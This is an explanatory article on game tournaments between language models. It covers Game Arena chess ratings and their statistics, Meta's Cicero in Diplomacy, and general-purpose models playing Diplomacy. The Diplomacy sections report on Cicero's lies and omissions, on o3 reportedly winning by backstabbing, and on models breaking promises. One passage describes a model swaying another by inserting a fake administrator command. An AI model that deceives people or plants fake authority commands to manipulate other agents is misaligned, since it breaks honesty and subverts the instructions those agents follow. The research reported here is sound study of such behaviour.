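# Strategic game tournaments between language models

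## How a tournament ranks language models

In a strategic game tournament between language models, systems such as OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude play chess, poker or another game of skill against one another, and the organisers rank them by the results. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to write replies to text. To play a game, it receives a written description of the position and writes down a move. Researchers have long tested programs on games, most famously Deep Blue on chess and AlphaGo on Go, but those programs could do nothing else. The newer tournaments enter general-purpose models, which people also use for office work and programming, and the organisers hope to learn about reasoning as well as chess.

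### Why organisers use match results

Researchers usually test language models on a fixed set of questions with known answers. These sets become less useful over time because models improve until they all score near the maximum and the scores no longer distinguish them (researchers call this saturation), and because the questions leak into the text used to train later models. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes such leakage in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from public software projects that a model has to fix. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce, for some tasks, either the original human fix or exact details of the problem's wording. Models that had seen a task were also more likely to solve it, so a higher score could reflect more exposure rather than more skill.

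Fresh questions avoid the leak, but if they have no answer key, someone must judge the answers. Many researchers now use another language model as the judge. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare pairs of answers on 29 tasks, 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its own most frequent verdict on the same pair, and on one reasoning task 56% did. The two judges agreed on 76% of the tasks. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of nearly equal quality and shuffled their order, so verdicts on easier comparisons would probably vary less. Yagubyan also cites earlier work by Clark and colleagues, who found human evaluators of generated text inconsistent on about 20% of pairs.

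Larger and newer judges may give more consistent answers when asked again and still be wrong. In *MEDit-Bench* (2026), a test of video editing, Gemini 3 Pro compared human-edited videos with AI-edited ones. The human version won 55.6% of the time when it came first and 20.2% when it came second. Repeated runs in the same order agreed in 83% to 87% of cases, so repeating the comparison in that order would not have revealed the problem. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that three smaller models contradicted themselves in 25.3% to 76.2% of cases when the order of the answers changed, and proposes making every comparison in both orders. This evens out the preference for a position but does not establish which answer is better.

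A chess game doesn't need a judge who can tell good moves from bad, because even a short program can verify a checkmate. There is no answer key to leak, and the test gets harder as the opponents improve. Recall may still contribute to a win, though. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue that such games are too deep to learn by rote, but they also found that every model favoured the same chess opening, the Sicilian Defence. They suspect that memorised openings partly explain why weaker models make few illegal moves early in a game.

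### Game Arena and its harness

The platform behind that technical report, Game Arena, belongs to the data-science competition site Kaggle and Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Virtualization Review's *Google's Kaggle Game Arena AI Models Hold Chess Tourney to Evaluate Performance* (2025) dates the announcement to 4 August 2025. Google's launch post, *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, presents the platform as a public place where models compete head to head and outcomes can be checked, in answer to the problems with fixed tests and human votes. The platform opened with chess. It added poker and Werewolf, a party game about finding hidden enemies, in February 2026, and by November of that year it had a combined rating over ten games.

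Kelly (2026) is generous in calling the platform independent in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*. Kelly is a product manager at Google DeepMind, Google has owned Kaggle since 2017, and Google's Gemini models are among the entrants. The organisers do, however, publish the code and the game records for outsiders to inspect.

Results depend a good deal on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. On each turn in chess, the harness gives the model the position of every piece in a standard one-line notation, the moves so far, and the colour it is playing, but no list of legal moves. It prompts the model to reason step by step and then give the strongest move in a fixed format. The harness extracts the move from the reply, ignores small notation errors such as a missing check sign, and plays the move if it is legal. If the move is illegal, the harness tells the model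 so without giving a reason, and the model tries again. A model that fails on its first attempt and all three retries loses the game.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues give reasons for several of these choices. They include the list of moves in the prompt as well as the coded position because some early models could not read the code reliably. They ask for the strongest move because a model might otherwise treat the task as a friendly game. Other choices would have been just as defensible and would have produced different results, so a rating describes a model together with its harness. A harness that listed the legal moves, for example, would help models that lose by making illegal ones. The same platform is more lenient in poker, where a second illegal action in a row counts as a check (passing without a bet) or a fold, so the model loses at most the chips it has already put into that hand.

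### Kinds of game and kinds of tournament

Chess is a game of perfect information, since both players see everything that matters to the result, while poker is a game of imperfect information, because each player holds cards the other cannot see. Chess and two-player poker are both zero-sum, meaning that one side gains exactly what the other loses. In a general-sum game, both sides can gain or lose together. The bargaining game on Game Arena is general-sum, since both players get nothing if they fail to agree. Neither player knows what the items on the table are worth to the other. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes ten games, five of which are two-player, zero-sum and of perfect information. In those five, a win or a loss sums up the outcome well. Hidden cards add luck, so an organiser needs more play to identify the better player. In bargaining, a record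 of who got more doesn't show whether the two sides struck a good deal.

Organisers also have to decide who plays whom. Game Arena opened with a knockout, in which losers drop out. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), eight models played best-of-four chess matches, with one round on each of three days. *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* adds that earlier test matches determined the seeding. A knockout is easy to follow but yields little information. With eight entrants, there are only seven matches, four models play just one, and the second-best model can go out in the first round if it meets the best.

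In a round robin, every entrant plays every other, so eight models form 28 pairings. Google treated the knockout as an exhibition and reserved the official ranking for a round robin, for which it promised more than a hundred matches per pair. The 2026 technical report has 40 games per pair, with each model playing 20 games as each colour to cancel out the advantage of moving first. Its chess table has 11 models, which makes 55 pairs and 2,200 games. The number of pairs rises steeply as models are added. A field of 39 models has 741 pairs, and Game Arena has since stopped giving every pair the same number of games.

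### From results to ratings

In a complete round robin, each model's share of the points already gives an order. A rating also expresses how far apart the entrants are, and it still works when some pairs have played less than others. The usual basis is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every player one positive number, its strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

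P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

So a player of strength 3 should beat a player of strength 1 three times out of four. The strengths can't be observed directly, so a computer searches for the set that would make the actual results most probable, counting a draw as half a win and half a loss. If a player has won every game, the fit keeps improving as its estimated strength grows, with no upper limit. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) keeps the estimates finite by adding a small penalty on extreme strengths.

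Elo ratings, named after the chess statistician Arpad Elo, express the same strengths on a more convenient scale:

R = 400 × log₁₀(strength)

If D is A's rating minus B's, the formula for the probability becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A rating lead of 400 points means expected odds of ten to one, a lead of 200 points means an expected score of 76%, and a lead of 100 points means 64%. Only differences between ratings matter, so adding 500 points to every player's rating changes no prediction. The zero point is therefore a convention, and Game Arena's technical report sets the weakest model's rating to zero.

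In that report's chess table, Gemini 3 Pro Preview has a rating of 1325 and OpenAI's o3 has a rating of 1009, a gap of 316 points. Dividing the gap by 400 gives 0.79, and 10 to the power of 0.79 is about 6.2. The odds are therefore 6.2 to 1 in Gemini's favor, so it should score 6.2 / 7.2, or about 86%, which is about 34 points over their 40 games. DeepSeek V3.2 is at the bottom of the table with a rating of 0, and its 1325-point gap from Gemini implies odds of roughly 2,000 to 1. Forty games are too few to measure such odds, so the figure depends on the models in between, each of which beat the one below it by a more measurable margin.

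Chess federations traditionally update Elo ratings after each event, so the ratings depend on the order of the games. This suits people, who improve and decline. *SciArena* (2025), which ranks models on questions about scientific literature, avoids this dependence by using a single Bradley–Terry fit over all comparisons. The choice is easy to defend for a fixed version of a language model, since its underlying skill does not change between games.

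### How firm the numbers are

A second run of the same tournament would give somewhat different ratings. Organisers use the bootstrap to estimate how much they would differ. A computer draws 2,200 games at random from the 2,200 played, putting each one back after drawing it, so some games appear more than once and others not at all. It then fits the ratings to this sample and repeats the procedure several hundred times. The range containing the middle 95% of a model's ratings is its bootstrap interval.

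The interval for Gemini 3 Pro Preview runs from 1217 to 1428, and the interval for o3 from 928 to 1107. Even at their closest, the two are 110 points apart, which corresponds to an expected score of 65% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, so there is little doubt that it is the stronger model under these conditions. Gemini 3 Flash Preview is rated 1297, with an interval of 1205 to 1405. This covers nearly the same range as the interval for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, so the tournament did not settle the order of the top two. DeepSeek V3.2 has an interval of zero width because its rating is fixed as the zero of the scale, and the uncertainty about its play is included in the other models' intervals.

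The bootstrap measures how much the ratings depend on which games happened to be played. It cannot detect a fault in the Bradley–Terry formula, which makes a strong assumption called transitivity: if A beats B and B beats C, then A also beats C. The formula also fixes the odds, so if A is a three-to-one favorite over B, and B is a three-to-one favorite over C, then A must be a nine-to-one favorite over C. If three players beat each other in a circle, like rock, paper and scissors, no ranking fits their results, and the formula can at best rate them equal.

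Real chess programs break the assumption. *CHSM8* (2026) presents a program that plays chess in a style described in words. One version earned a rating of 1890 from games against Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, set to reduced strength. Two rival programs earned 2001 and 2021 in the same way. By the formula, the new program should have scored about 35% and 32% against them, but it scored 57.5% and 56.1%. At that setting, Stockfish mixes deliberate mistakes into strong play, and handling such an opponent is a separate skill. A joint fit over more than 64,000 games among many opponents reduced the problem but did not eliminate it, so *CHSM8* describes its intervals as optimistic and its order of players as more reliable than the numbers. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) cites an earlier analysis in which the Bradley–Terry model was also a poor fit to matches among about 200 chess programs.

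A small tournament can suggest circles, as in rock-paper-scissors, that would disappear with more games. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found no circles among eight models in the full record of 31,472 games of Werewolf, but samples of 1,000 games contained about two on average. Even when models stand in a consistent order, with no circles, the distances between them can still violate the formula.

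### What the scale leaves out

A chess rating of 1325 on Game Arena means 1,325 points above DeepSeek V3.2, the lowest-rated model, which is set at zero. It isn't comparable to a club player's 1325, and it would change if a weaker model joined and became the new zero. Plomecka and colleagues partly address this in their later leaderboard by tying the scale to the average of a fixed group of older models, but they still warn that all their ratings depend on which models took part. Relative ratings like these can rank a group of beginners correctly without showing that they are beginners. Google acknowledged in the launch post that specialised engines would certainly beat every leading language model, which games among the language models alone could not have shown.

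A tournament's ratings can be compared with outside ratings only if players of known strength take part. The technical report does this for chess by matching the models against Stockfish at several skill levels and taking approximate ratings from CCRL, a rating list for chess programs. The estimate is less reliable for models weaker or stronger than the Stockfish levels used, and *CHSM8* gives reason for caution about any rating that comes from a single engine. CCRL ratings also come from games between programs, so they are not directly comparable with human ratings. The direct way to compare models with people is to have them play each other, as Meta did in 2022 when it entered its program Cicero in a league of human Diplomacy players.

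## Diplomacy: Cicero against people, then general-purpose models against each other

Diplomacy is a board game about the European powers on the eve of the First World War. Seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once. The game has no dice or hidden cards, but players cannot see what the others have promised one another or what orders they are writing. Researchers have used it for several decades to study negotiation between programs. In 2022 Meta presented Cicero as the first program to play the full game at a human level, in ordinary English. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes how Cicero worked and how it fared against people.

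### The rules

Each player runs one power: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The map has 75 regions, of which 34 are supply centres, and a player who controls 18 centres wins outright. At the end of each game year, a player with more centres than units may build new units, and a player with fewer must disband some.

Each game year has two rounds of movement. Before each round, the players talk in pairs about anything they like, and then everyone submits one order for each army or fleet. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring region or support another unit, and a fleet can carry an army across water. All units are equally strong, and each support adds one to the strength of the unit it helps. When two sides are equal, neither moves. Players therefore make little progress alone, and much of the talk is about getting support from other players' units.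 Agreements are not binding. England can promise to support Germany's move into Sweden and then write a different order, and Germany finds out only when everyone's orders take effect.

Most games end before anyone reaches 18 centres, so organisers need a way to score an unfinished board. According to the supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Cicero's games stopped at the end of the game year 1908. An outright winner scored 100%; otherwise, each player's score was proportional to the square of the number of centres they held. If the seven players finish with 10, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 0 centres, the squares add up to 238, so the leader gets 100/238, or 42%, and the player with three centres gets 4%.

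The shares always add up to 100%, but any two players can gain together at the expense of the rest. In a two-player zero-sum game, a program that trains by playing against itself will, with enough computing power, approach a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. Self-play has no such guarantee when players need allies. Meta's researchers had found this out with an earlier self-play program, which was superhuman in two-player versions of Diplomacy but did poorly in games with several people, because its play broke the conventions that potential allies expected it to follow.

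### How Cicero chose its moves and messages

Cicero consisted of a planner, which worked out the strategy, and a language model, which put the plan into words. Both drew on records of 125,261 games from the website webDiplomacy. Of these, 40,408 included the players' conversations, which contained nearly 13 million messages. The language model had 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training) and was far smaller than the general-purpose models that later played the game.

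On every turn Cicero began by predicting the other players. An imitation model, which had learned from human games, looked at the board and the conversation so far and gave a probability to each set of orders a player might submit. If England had just agreed to withdraw a fleet, a withdrawal became more likely. Imitation alone was too brittle, since such a model picks up accidental links between what people write and what they do. The planner therefore assumed that each player also wanted a good result. It gave player i the goal of maximising

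U = u − λ × D(π, τ)

Here π is the set of probabilities with which the player chooses among possible orders, and u is the result the player can expect from them, given how the others play. τ stands for the imitation model's probabilities, and D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far π departs from them. The number λ sets the price of departing from human habit. The planner solved this in many rounds. In each round it gave every order a a probability proportional to

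τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ)

where Q(a) is the value of that order against the other players' current strategies, and it averaged the results over the rounds.

To see what λ does, suppose people in a certain position retreat 80% of the time and attack 20%, but an attack is worth 0.4 and a retreat 0.3. With λ at 1, the formula predicts an attack 22% of the time, close to human habit. With λ at 0.1 it predicts 40%, and with λ at 0.01 almost 100%. Cicero used a small λ, 0.003, for its own moves so that it could abandon human habits that were bad. It kept its predictions of other people closer to the way people play. Its estimates of what moves were worth came from self-play under the same constraint, which kept the practice games recognisably human.

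The formula was also Cicero's only defence against lies, weighing what a message suggested against what the sender stood to gain. In one published example Cicero, as France, proposed ending a fight with England. When England agreed, Cicero put the chance of an English retreat at 85% and pulled its own fleet back. When England answered with hostility, Cicero put the chance of an attack at about 90% and kept its defences in place. When England agreed on condition that France also vacate Kiel and Holland, the planner rejected the condition because it would have left France too exposed.

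Cicero turned its plan into an "intent", which consisted of one set of orders for itself and one for the person it was writing to. Its own orders were the ones it meant to carry out that turn. For the recipient, the planner chose the orders most useful to Cicero among those the recipient might plausibly agree to. The language model then wrote a message to match the intent. For example, if the intent was for Cicero, playing Italy, to take Bulgaria with Austria's help, the message might politely ask Austria for support there.

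To train the model to follow intents, the researchers had to label millions of old messages with the orders they implied. The orders players actually gave would have been misleading labels, because players lie and change their minds. So to infer what each message implied when it was sent, the researchers used a model trained on conversations in which nobody appeared to be lying. On a small test set, these labels matched the content of the message 97% of the time, against 77% for a simpler method.

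Finally, Cicero filtered its drafts. A group of 16 classifiers caught 83% of the nonsense in a test on 362 examples. Another filter removed messages that contradicted the intent, though it found only 65% of them. A third estimated how each draft would change the other players' behaviour and dropped those that would hurt Cicero, such as a message telling a neighbour where Cicero was about to attack. The intents had improved the messages even before filtering. Diplomacy experts who read drafts for 126 situations judged that 87% fitted the board and 93% fitted the plan, compared with 62% and 76% for a version of the model that saw neither the board nor an intent.

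### The league of 2022

Meta entered Cicero in a "blitz" league on webDiplomacy, where it played 40 games against 82 people from 19 August to 13 October 2022. Cicero sent 5,277 messages, about 130 a game. The league allowed five minutes of negotiation per turn so a whole game could fit into two hours.

Cicero's mean score was 25.8% and its opponents' was 12.4%, which is the basis for Meta's statement that it scored more than twice the human average. The second figure follows from the first, because the seven players' shares add up to 100% and the six opponents split whatever Cicero didn't take. An equal share would be one seventh, or 14.3%, and Cicero's score was 1.8 times that.

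Bakhtin and colleagues also report that Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Excluding one-time players makes the ranking steadier, because a single game can give a player any score from 0 to 100%, but it could have moved Cicero's percentile in either direction. Even a two-game average is very noisy, while Cicero's average covered 40 games. In a harder test, among the 19 participants who played five or more games, Cicero came second.

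It also won an eight-game tournament within the league. Of the 21 people and programs that took part, only six played at least five games. Participants could enter up to six games, and the organisers ranked them by the average of their best three, which favoured those who played more often.

The opponents did not know that one player was a program. The website told users in general terms that it took part in AI research, but Meta revealed Cicero's identity only afterwards, when it also asked players for permission to publish their conversations. The researchers wanted to know whether Cicero could pass as a person, and they expected people to treat it differently if they knew. In an earlier experiment without conversation, several players had tried to find the program to attack it. In the league, nobody raised a suspicion during play, though one person mentioned one in the chat after a game.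 Bakhtin and colleagues think the five-minute limit helped. Cicero sometimes contradicted its plans or misread the board, but people in a hurry do that too, and longer negotiations would probably have exposed more of these mistakes.

### Whether talk or tactics won the games

A player can do well at Diplomacy by negotiating well or by choosing good moves, and the league results do not separate the two. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate them in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. They first ran 180 games between seven copies of Cicero, four of them silent and three able to send messages. In a third of the games those three wrote normally, in another third only their messages about moves got through, and in the rest the recipients got random messages from old games instead.

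Talking made little difference. The most helpful condition, in which only messages about moves got through, added 0.2 supply centres, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing as France instead of Russia, the middling power, added 2.8. The result is good evidence that Cicero's tactics do not depend on its messages. It is weaker evidence about games with people, who may take offence or assume the worst when a neighbour doesn't reply, because copies of one program can predict each other well without speaking.

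Meta's work supports the view that a program can do well largely through tactics. In the same year, Meta built Diplodocus for Gunboat Diplomacy, the silent version of the game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) quotes an account of a game in which Diplodocus moved into an Austrian home centre early on. Gunboat players would often read that as an act of war, but Diplodocus still finished in an extremely strong position.

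Wongkamjan and colleagues then ran 24 games with people recruited on Diplomacy forums and paid at least $70 a game. Each game had two to four human players, Cicero filled the other places, and turns lasted ten minutes. This time the players knew that a program was present. Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so its copies would have won about 14 games if every seat had been equally likely to win. Cicero also finished with more centres on average than people did with each of the seven powers. The gap was small for Italy (4.1 centres against 3.9) and very large for Austria (7.9 against 1.0) and Turkey (6.9 against 1.1). People also had some luck with the draw, since they played France, the easiest power, 14 times, more than any other.

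To measure persuasion, the researchers recorded each player's planned orders before players began talking. An attempt succeeded when a player made a suggested move that was not in their original plan. People and Cicero tried to persuade equally often, in about 8% of their messages. People succeeded 21.1% of the time with other people, and Cicero succeeded 10.9% of the time. The researchers conclude that Cicero wins through strategy and has not mastered communication.

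The comparison is not quite fair to Cicero, because the players were looking for the program and became good at finding it. Their guesses reached an F-score of 0.81 by the end of the game. An F-score combines how many of the programs a player found with how many of the accusations were right, and 1 is perfect. Even people who had never encountered Cicero before reached 0.77. A player who has identified a neighbour as a machine may reject its suggestions for that reason alone. The 2022 league, where nobody was looking for a program, might have produced a different figure, but Meta did not collect planned orders from Cicero's opponents there.

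Among people, talk does seem to correlate weakly with success. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) had a language model label messages from human games on webDiplomacy with eight tactics, such as discussing moves, building rapport and apologising. All eight correlated with gaining centres in the same year. The strongest correlation, for discussing moves, was 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation in gains. Eventual winners used more of these tactics than losers did, even after controlling for how many centres a player held. The talk may not have caused the gains, since a player whose alliance is going well has more to discuss. Still, the results suggest that people benefit from conversation in a way that Cicero's copies did not.

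### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Lying is common in Diplomacy, but Bakhtin and colleagues claimed that Cicero reached a human level without much of it. They wrote that they had controlled its dialogue so that it was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partner". The design gives this claim some support, since Cicero based its messages on the move it planned to make that turn.

The same design also allowed Cicero to send false messages. The planner revised its plan after every message sent or received, so a statement could be true when Cicero sent it and false by the time Cicero moved, and Cicero did not have to tell the other player about the change. The filter for messages that contradicted the plan missed about a third of them. When Cicero wrote about later turns, its stated intents came from a model of what people usually do, not from a plan of its own. Cicero also left attacks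 unmentioned when the value filter removed messages that would have revealed them.

In the 24 games studied in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, players marked every message they received as truth or lie. They marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, twice the 7.1% for messages from other people. But players were very poor at identifying lies. In the conversations between people, recipients marked 162 messages as lies and senders admitted to 45, with only five messages in both groups.

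A second measure compared what players had agreed to with the orders they gave. By this count, Cicero broke its word to people in 0.76% of messages, while people broke theirs to each other in 1.5% and to Cicero in 1.2%. These rates come from an automatic detector that was right in only about half of the cases it flagged and could not recognise a false promise of a general alliance. The true gap between people and Cicero could easily be smaller or larger than two to one. Cicero was probably more truthful about its next move than the people it played, and the rates do not support the picture of a master deceiver in some press coverage. But Meta's phrase is an overstatement if it also covers promises about later years.

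People were more willing to lie to Cicero than to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues report 273 admitted lies to Cicero and 45 to other people, or 3.7% and 0.6% of all messages that people sent. But people also wrote to Cicero more than twice as often as to each other. Lies made up 5.3% of the messages to Cicero and 2.0% of the messages to other people, which is still a clear difference but much smaller than the sixfold gap in the counts.

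### General-purpose models take the seats

Cicero could only play Diplomacy. In June 2025 Alex Duffy and colleagues launched a version of the game through the online publication Every in which unmodified models play all seven powers. Every's *AI Diplomacy* lists 18 models, including OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek's R1. Seven played at a time, and viewers could watch the games on a live stream. Each model could send up to five messages per negotiation phase, privately or to everyone.

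At launch, the makers' post in Product Hunt's *AI Diplomacy* described o3 winning by lying and backstabbing, and Claude Opus 4 refusing to betray anyone even when it was losing. Parrott, in *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You*, adds that R1 opened with a threat and changed its manner depending on the country it played. These impressions come from people who watched many games, but they are hard to weigh without counts of how often each behavior occurred. Duffy describes R1's aggression as unprompted. However, the standard instructions his group later published gave each model the goal of world domination and directed it to expand aggressively. If the first games used similar wording, some of the aggression came from the prompt.

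*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) turned the project into a way to measure models. Its harness describes the board in text and lists, for each unit, the neighbouring regions, the nearest enemy units and the nearest centres to capture. It also gives the model the orders from earlier turns and a private diary for notes. Unlike Game Arena's chess harness, it lists legal moves. A model that takes more than 30 seconds or gives an invalid order gets another try, and if that fails, its unit holds. The game engine still rejected 6% to 14% of orders.

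For the ranking, the model under test always played France, and the other six powers were all Devstral-Small, a small open model from the French company Mistral. Each model played 20 games with three rounds of negotiation per turn, up to the game year 1925. The score for a game was

last year alive + supply centres + (1925 − year of victory, for a winner)

The scores in the 2025 preprint by Duffy and colleagues imply that years are counted from 1900. A France that survives to 1925 with ten centres therefore scores 25 + 10 = 35, and one that wins in 1915 with 18 centres scores 25 + 18 + 10 = 53. Surviving to 1925 is worth 25 points by itself, more than half of the best model's average score. The preprint also lists each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers.

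| Model | Diplomacy score | Chatbot Arena rating |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 ± 3.1 | 1451 |
| Kimi-K2 | 40.6 ± 3.7 | 1420 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 ± 2.7 | 1409 |
| o4-mini | 39.1 ± 2.6 | 1396 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.0 ± 2.8 | 1330 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.1 ± 2.5 | 1316 |
| Qwen3 235B | 35.4 ± 2.1 | 1397 |
| Command A | 32.8 ± 1.3 | 1345 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 32.3 ± 1.1 | 1319 |
| Qwen3 30B | 31.6 ± 1.3 | 1329 |
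| Mistral Small 3.2 | 31.1 ± 1.1 | 1349 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 29.4 ± 1.0 | 1340 |

The margins of the top six overlap, so 20 games were not enough to rank them, but they were enough to separate that group from the bottom five. The paper presents the table as evidence that strategic skill grows with a model's size and general ability. The correlation between the two columns is 0.65, which is moderate for 12 models, and there are clear exceptions. For example, Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters and the lowest Arena rating in the table, scored higher than a Qwen model more than three times its size.

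Duffy and colleagues also tested how conversation affected the results. With messages allowed, o3 led Kimi-K2 by only 0.65 points, compared with 3.1 points in the same test without messages. The researchers suggest that o3's good relations with its neighbours made it reluctant to attack them. This is possible, but the two results do not establish it. The lead was statistically significant without messages (p = 0.021) and not with them (p = 0.79), but this does not show that the change in the lead was significant. Each score had a margin of error of three points or more, so the true lead with messages could also have been around three points.

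Later work has used newer models, but not always to rank them. *Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) uses GPT-5.4 as the opponent and reports that a specially trained agent performed about as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro and the open model GPT-OSS-120B. *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) moves the game to a map of ancient China and has Claude Opus 4.6 play all seven states, each with a different historical character. Because the same model plays every state, the results can help compare starting positions or assigned characters, but not models.

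### How far the prompt changes play

The weaker models in *Democratizing Diplomacy* made the mistake of leaving their units standing still. With the first version of the prompt, Mistral Small ordered a unit to hold 58.9% of the time. Three successive rewrites urged attack more strongly, and the last stated that holding never wins and that the model's units were conquerors rather than guards. The share of hold orders fell to 45.8%, then 40.8%, then 24.1%.

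With its parameters unchanged, Devstral-Small also won more games as France, going from three out of ten with the original prompt to nine out of ten with the last one, and it captured nearly twice as many centres. Ten games per prompt is a small sample, but if the prompts were equally good, a difference this large would turn up only about one time in fifty.

The ranking uses the plainer prompt to show how models behave without coaching. That is a reasonable choice, but it favors models that attack without being told to, and this habit alone may explain some of the gap between the top and bottom of the table. A model near the bottom might understand the game well enough and only need to be told to attack. The table doesn't show which low-ranked models are timid and which are weak, but repeating the ranking with the aggressive prompt for every model would be a good way to find out.

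The harness may also partly explain how often the models broke their promises. Duffy and colleagues used GPT-4o to identify promises in the messages of four models, over eight games each, and to judge from each model's next orders whether it had kept them. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2%. The models broke 66% to 76% of promises to support another unit, but only 10% to 30% of promises to stay neutral. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the models understand strategy, since they most often kept the promises that required them to give up the least.

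The models may also have broken promises by mistake. Staying neutral requires no order, whereas supporting an ally requires a correct one. According to the published instructions, the list of possible orders omits support for other powers' units, so the model has to work those orders out itself. When it writes its orders, it sees only its own earlier summary of the conversation. The judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so a forgotten promise or a badly written order would look like betrayal. These figures are not comparable with the rates of about 1% in the games with Cicero, which are shares of all messages, not of promises. The four models did not include o3 or Claude Opus 4, so the count neither confirms nor refutes the stories from the launch about a treacherous o3 and a loyal Claude.

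### What a win means against people and against models

Cicero earned its league score against people who play Diplomacy by choice and know its customs. To do well against them, a program must find allies among players who can turn to someone else if it makes no sense or behaves strangely. The result depends on those players not knowing that Cicero is a program. Once people knew that a program was playing, they soon identified it and lied to it more. Cicero still won most of those games, but it held more than half of the seats.

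*Democratizing Diplomacy* ranks general-purpose models only against one another, by how well each plays France against Devstral-Small. Keeping the power and opponent fixed saves money and makes the scores directly comparable, but it has the same weakness as rating a chess program only on games against Stockfish, because a model could be particularly good at beating that one opponent. France is also the easiest power, so success with it is weaker evidence of how well a model would play Austria, which has enemies on every side from the first turn.

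In two games that the preprint describes in detail, Kimi-K2 played very differently depending on its opponent. As France, it threatened Italy, played by Devstral-Small, got everything it had demanded, and invaded anyway. As Turkey, it gave Constantinople to Russia, played by o3, in exchange for a ceasefire, although it could have defended itself. Russia then took the rest of Turkey's territory, and Turkey agreed to disband its last unit and gave Russia information about Italy. Two games prove little about Kimi-K2 in general, but a score against six copies of Devstral-Small would measure only how it plays when it can bully its opponents.

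Models also fall for tricks that people would not. Duffy and colleagues had a model play Turkey, with all its neighbours as enemies, and told it to win them over by a particular method. Appeals to reason, fairness and empathy had almost no effect, and lies worked 11% of the time. The most effective method, which worked 31% of the time, was to insert a fake command from an administrator ordering the recipient to obey. The target was always Mistral Small, and success meant only that it stopped listing Turkey as an enemy, whether or not it helped Turkey on the board. Still, a player who discovered this trick could do better in a tournament between models without negotiating any better.

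## Chess: from the August 2025 exhibition to the current ratings

Chess involves no negotiation, so a model has to win with its moves alone. Game Arena opened in August 2025 with a three-day chess exhibition. A continuing chess ranking followed, which covered 39 models by November 2026.

### The exhibition

From 5 to 7 August 2025, eight models from six developers played in a knockout chess tournament. OpenAI's o3 was unbeaten and won the final 4–0 against Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. One of Google's Gemini models came third by beating another OpenAI model. Some games ended early because a model ran out of attempts to make a legal move. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lost its first-round match to o3 in this way.

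The BBC's *OpenAI beats Elon Musk's Grok in AI chess tournament* quotes Pedro Pinhata, a writer for Chess.com, who thought Grok 4 was by far the strongest player until the semi-finals. Grok 4 lost its queen repeatedly in the final. Musk had said beforehand that xAI "spent almost no effort on chess". Magnus Carlsen, the world's highest-rated player, who commented on the final, guessed that o3 played like a person rated about 1200 and Grok 4 like one rated about 800, both far below the level of a strong club player.

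Pinhata's change of mind shows how little can be learned from a few games. If two equally strong models play four games without draws, there is a one-in-eight chance that one of them wins 4–0. Even a model with an 80% chance of winning each match will win the three matches needed for the title only about half the time. The models also tend to choose the same opening, so the four games of a match may resemble one another and would then provide even less information than four independent games.

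A longer test, the round robin of early 2026, confirmed the order of the two finalists: o3 has a rating of 1009 and Grok 4 a rating of 773. That gap implies an expected score of about 80% for o3, and a player who wins 80% of games wins four in a row about 40% of the time. The 4–0 score was therefore unremarkable, though it made the difference look larger than it was. Newer models had replaced all the other exhibition entrants, so the round robin cannot confirm third place or the rest of the order.

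The number of games explains most of the difference in reliability. In the round robin, o3 played 400 games, and its rating is uncertain by about 90 points in either direction. Uncertainty shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of games, so the 12 games o3 played in the exhibition would leave a margin of about 500 points. Even hundreds of games may not be enough to identify the strongest model. Plomecka and colleagues describe a complete round robin of 18 models, played between December 2025 and May 2026, in which each model played 680 games. The top two finished 6.7 points apart, and the 95% interval for that difference ran from −62 to +67.

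### What a model has to do on each turn

Game Arena's harness gives a model the position and the moves so far as text, without a list of legal moves. It allows three retries after an illegal move. The models run with their developers' default settings and have no tools, so they cannot use a chess engine or draw a board with a program. They have to keep track of the pieces in their written reasoning.

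In a sample prompt from the technical report by Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, the game has reached move 54, and Black has a king, a rook and a pawn against a lone king. Black can checkmate at once by moving the rook two squares to the right. A person who knows the rules would probably see this on a board, but the model has to work it out from a line of letters and digits and the record of 54 moves.

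The game follows a line of the Sicilian Defence that appears in many chess books for nine moves on each side. White then gives up a knight for a pawn on move 11 and loses a rook for a bishop two moves later. Black soon leaves a knight where the white king can take it. This game was chosen to illustrate a prompt and is not evidence about models in general, but the full set of games shows a similar pattern.

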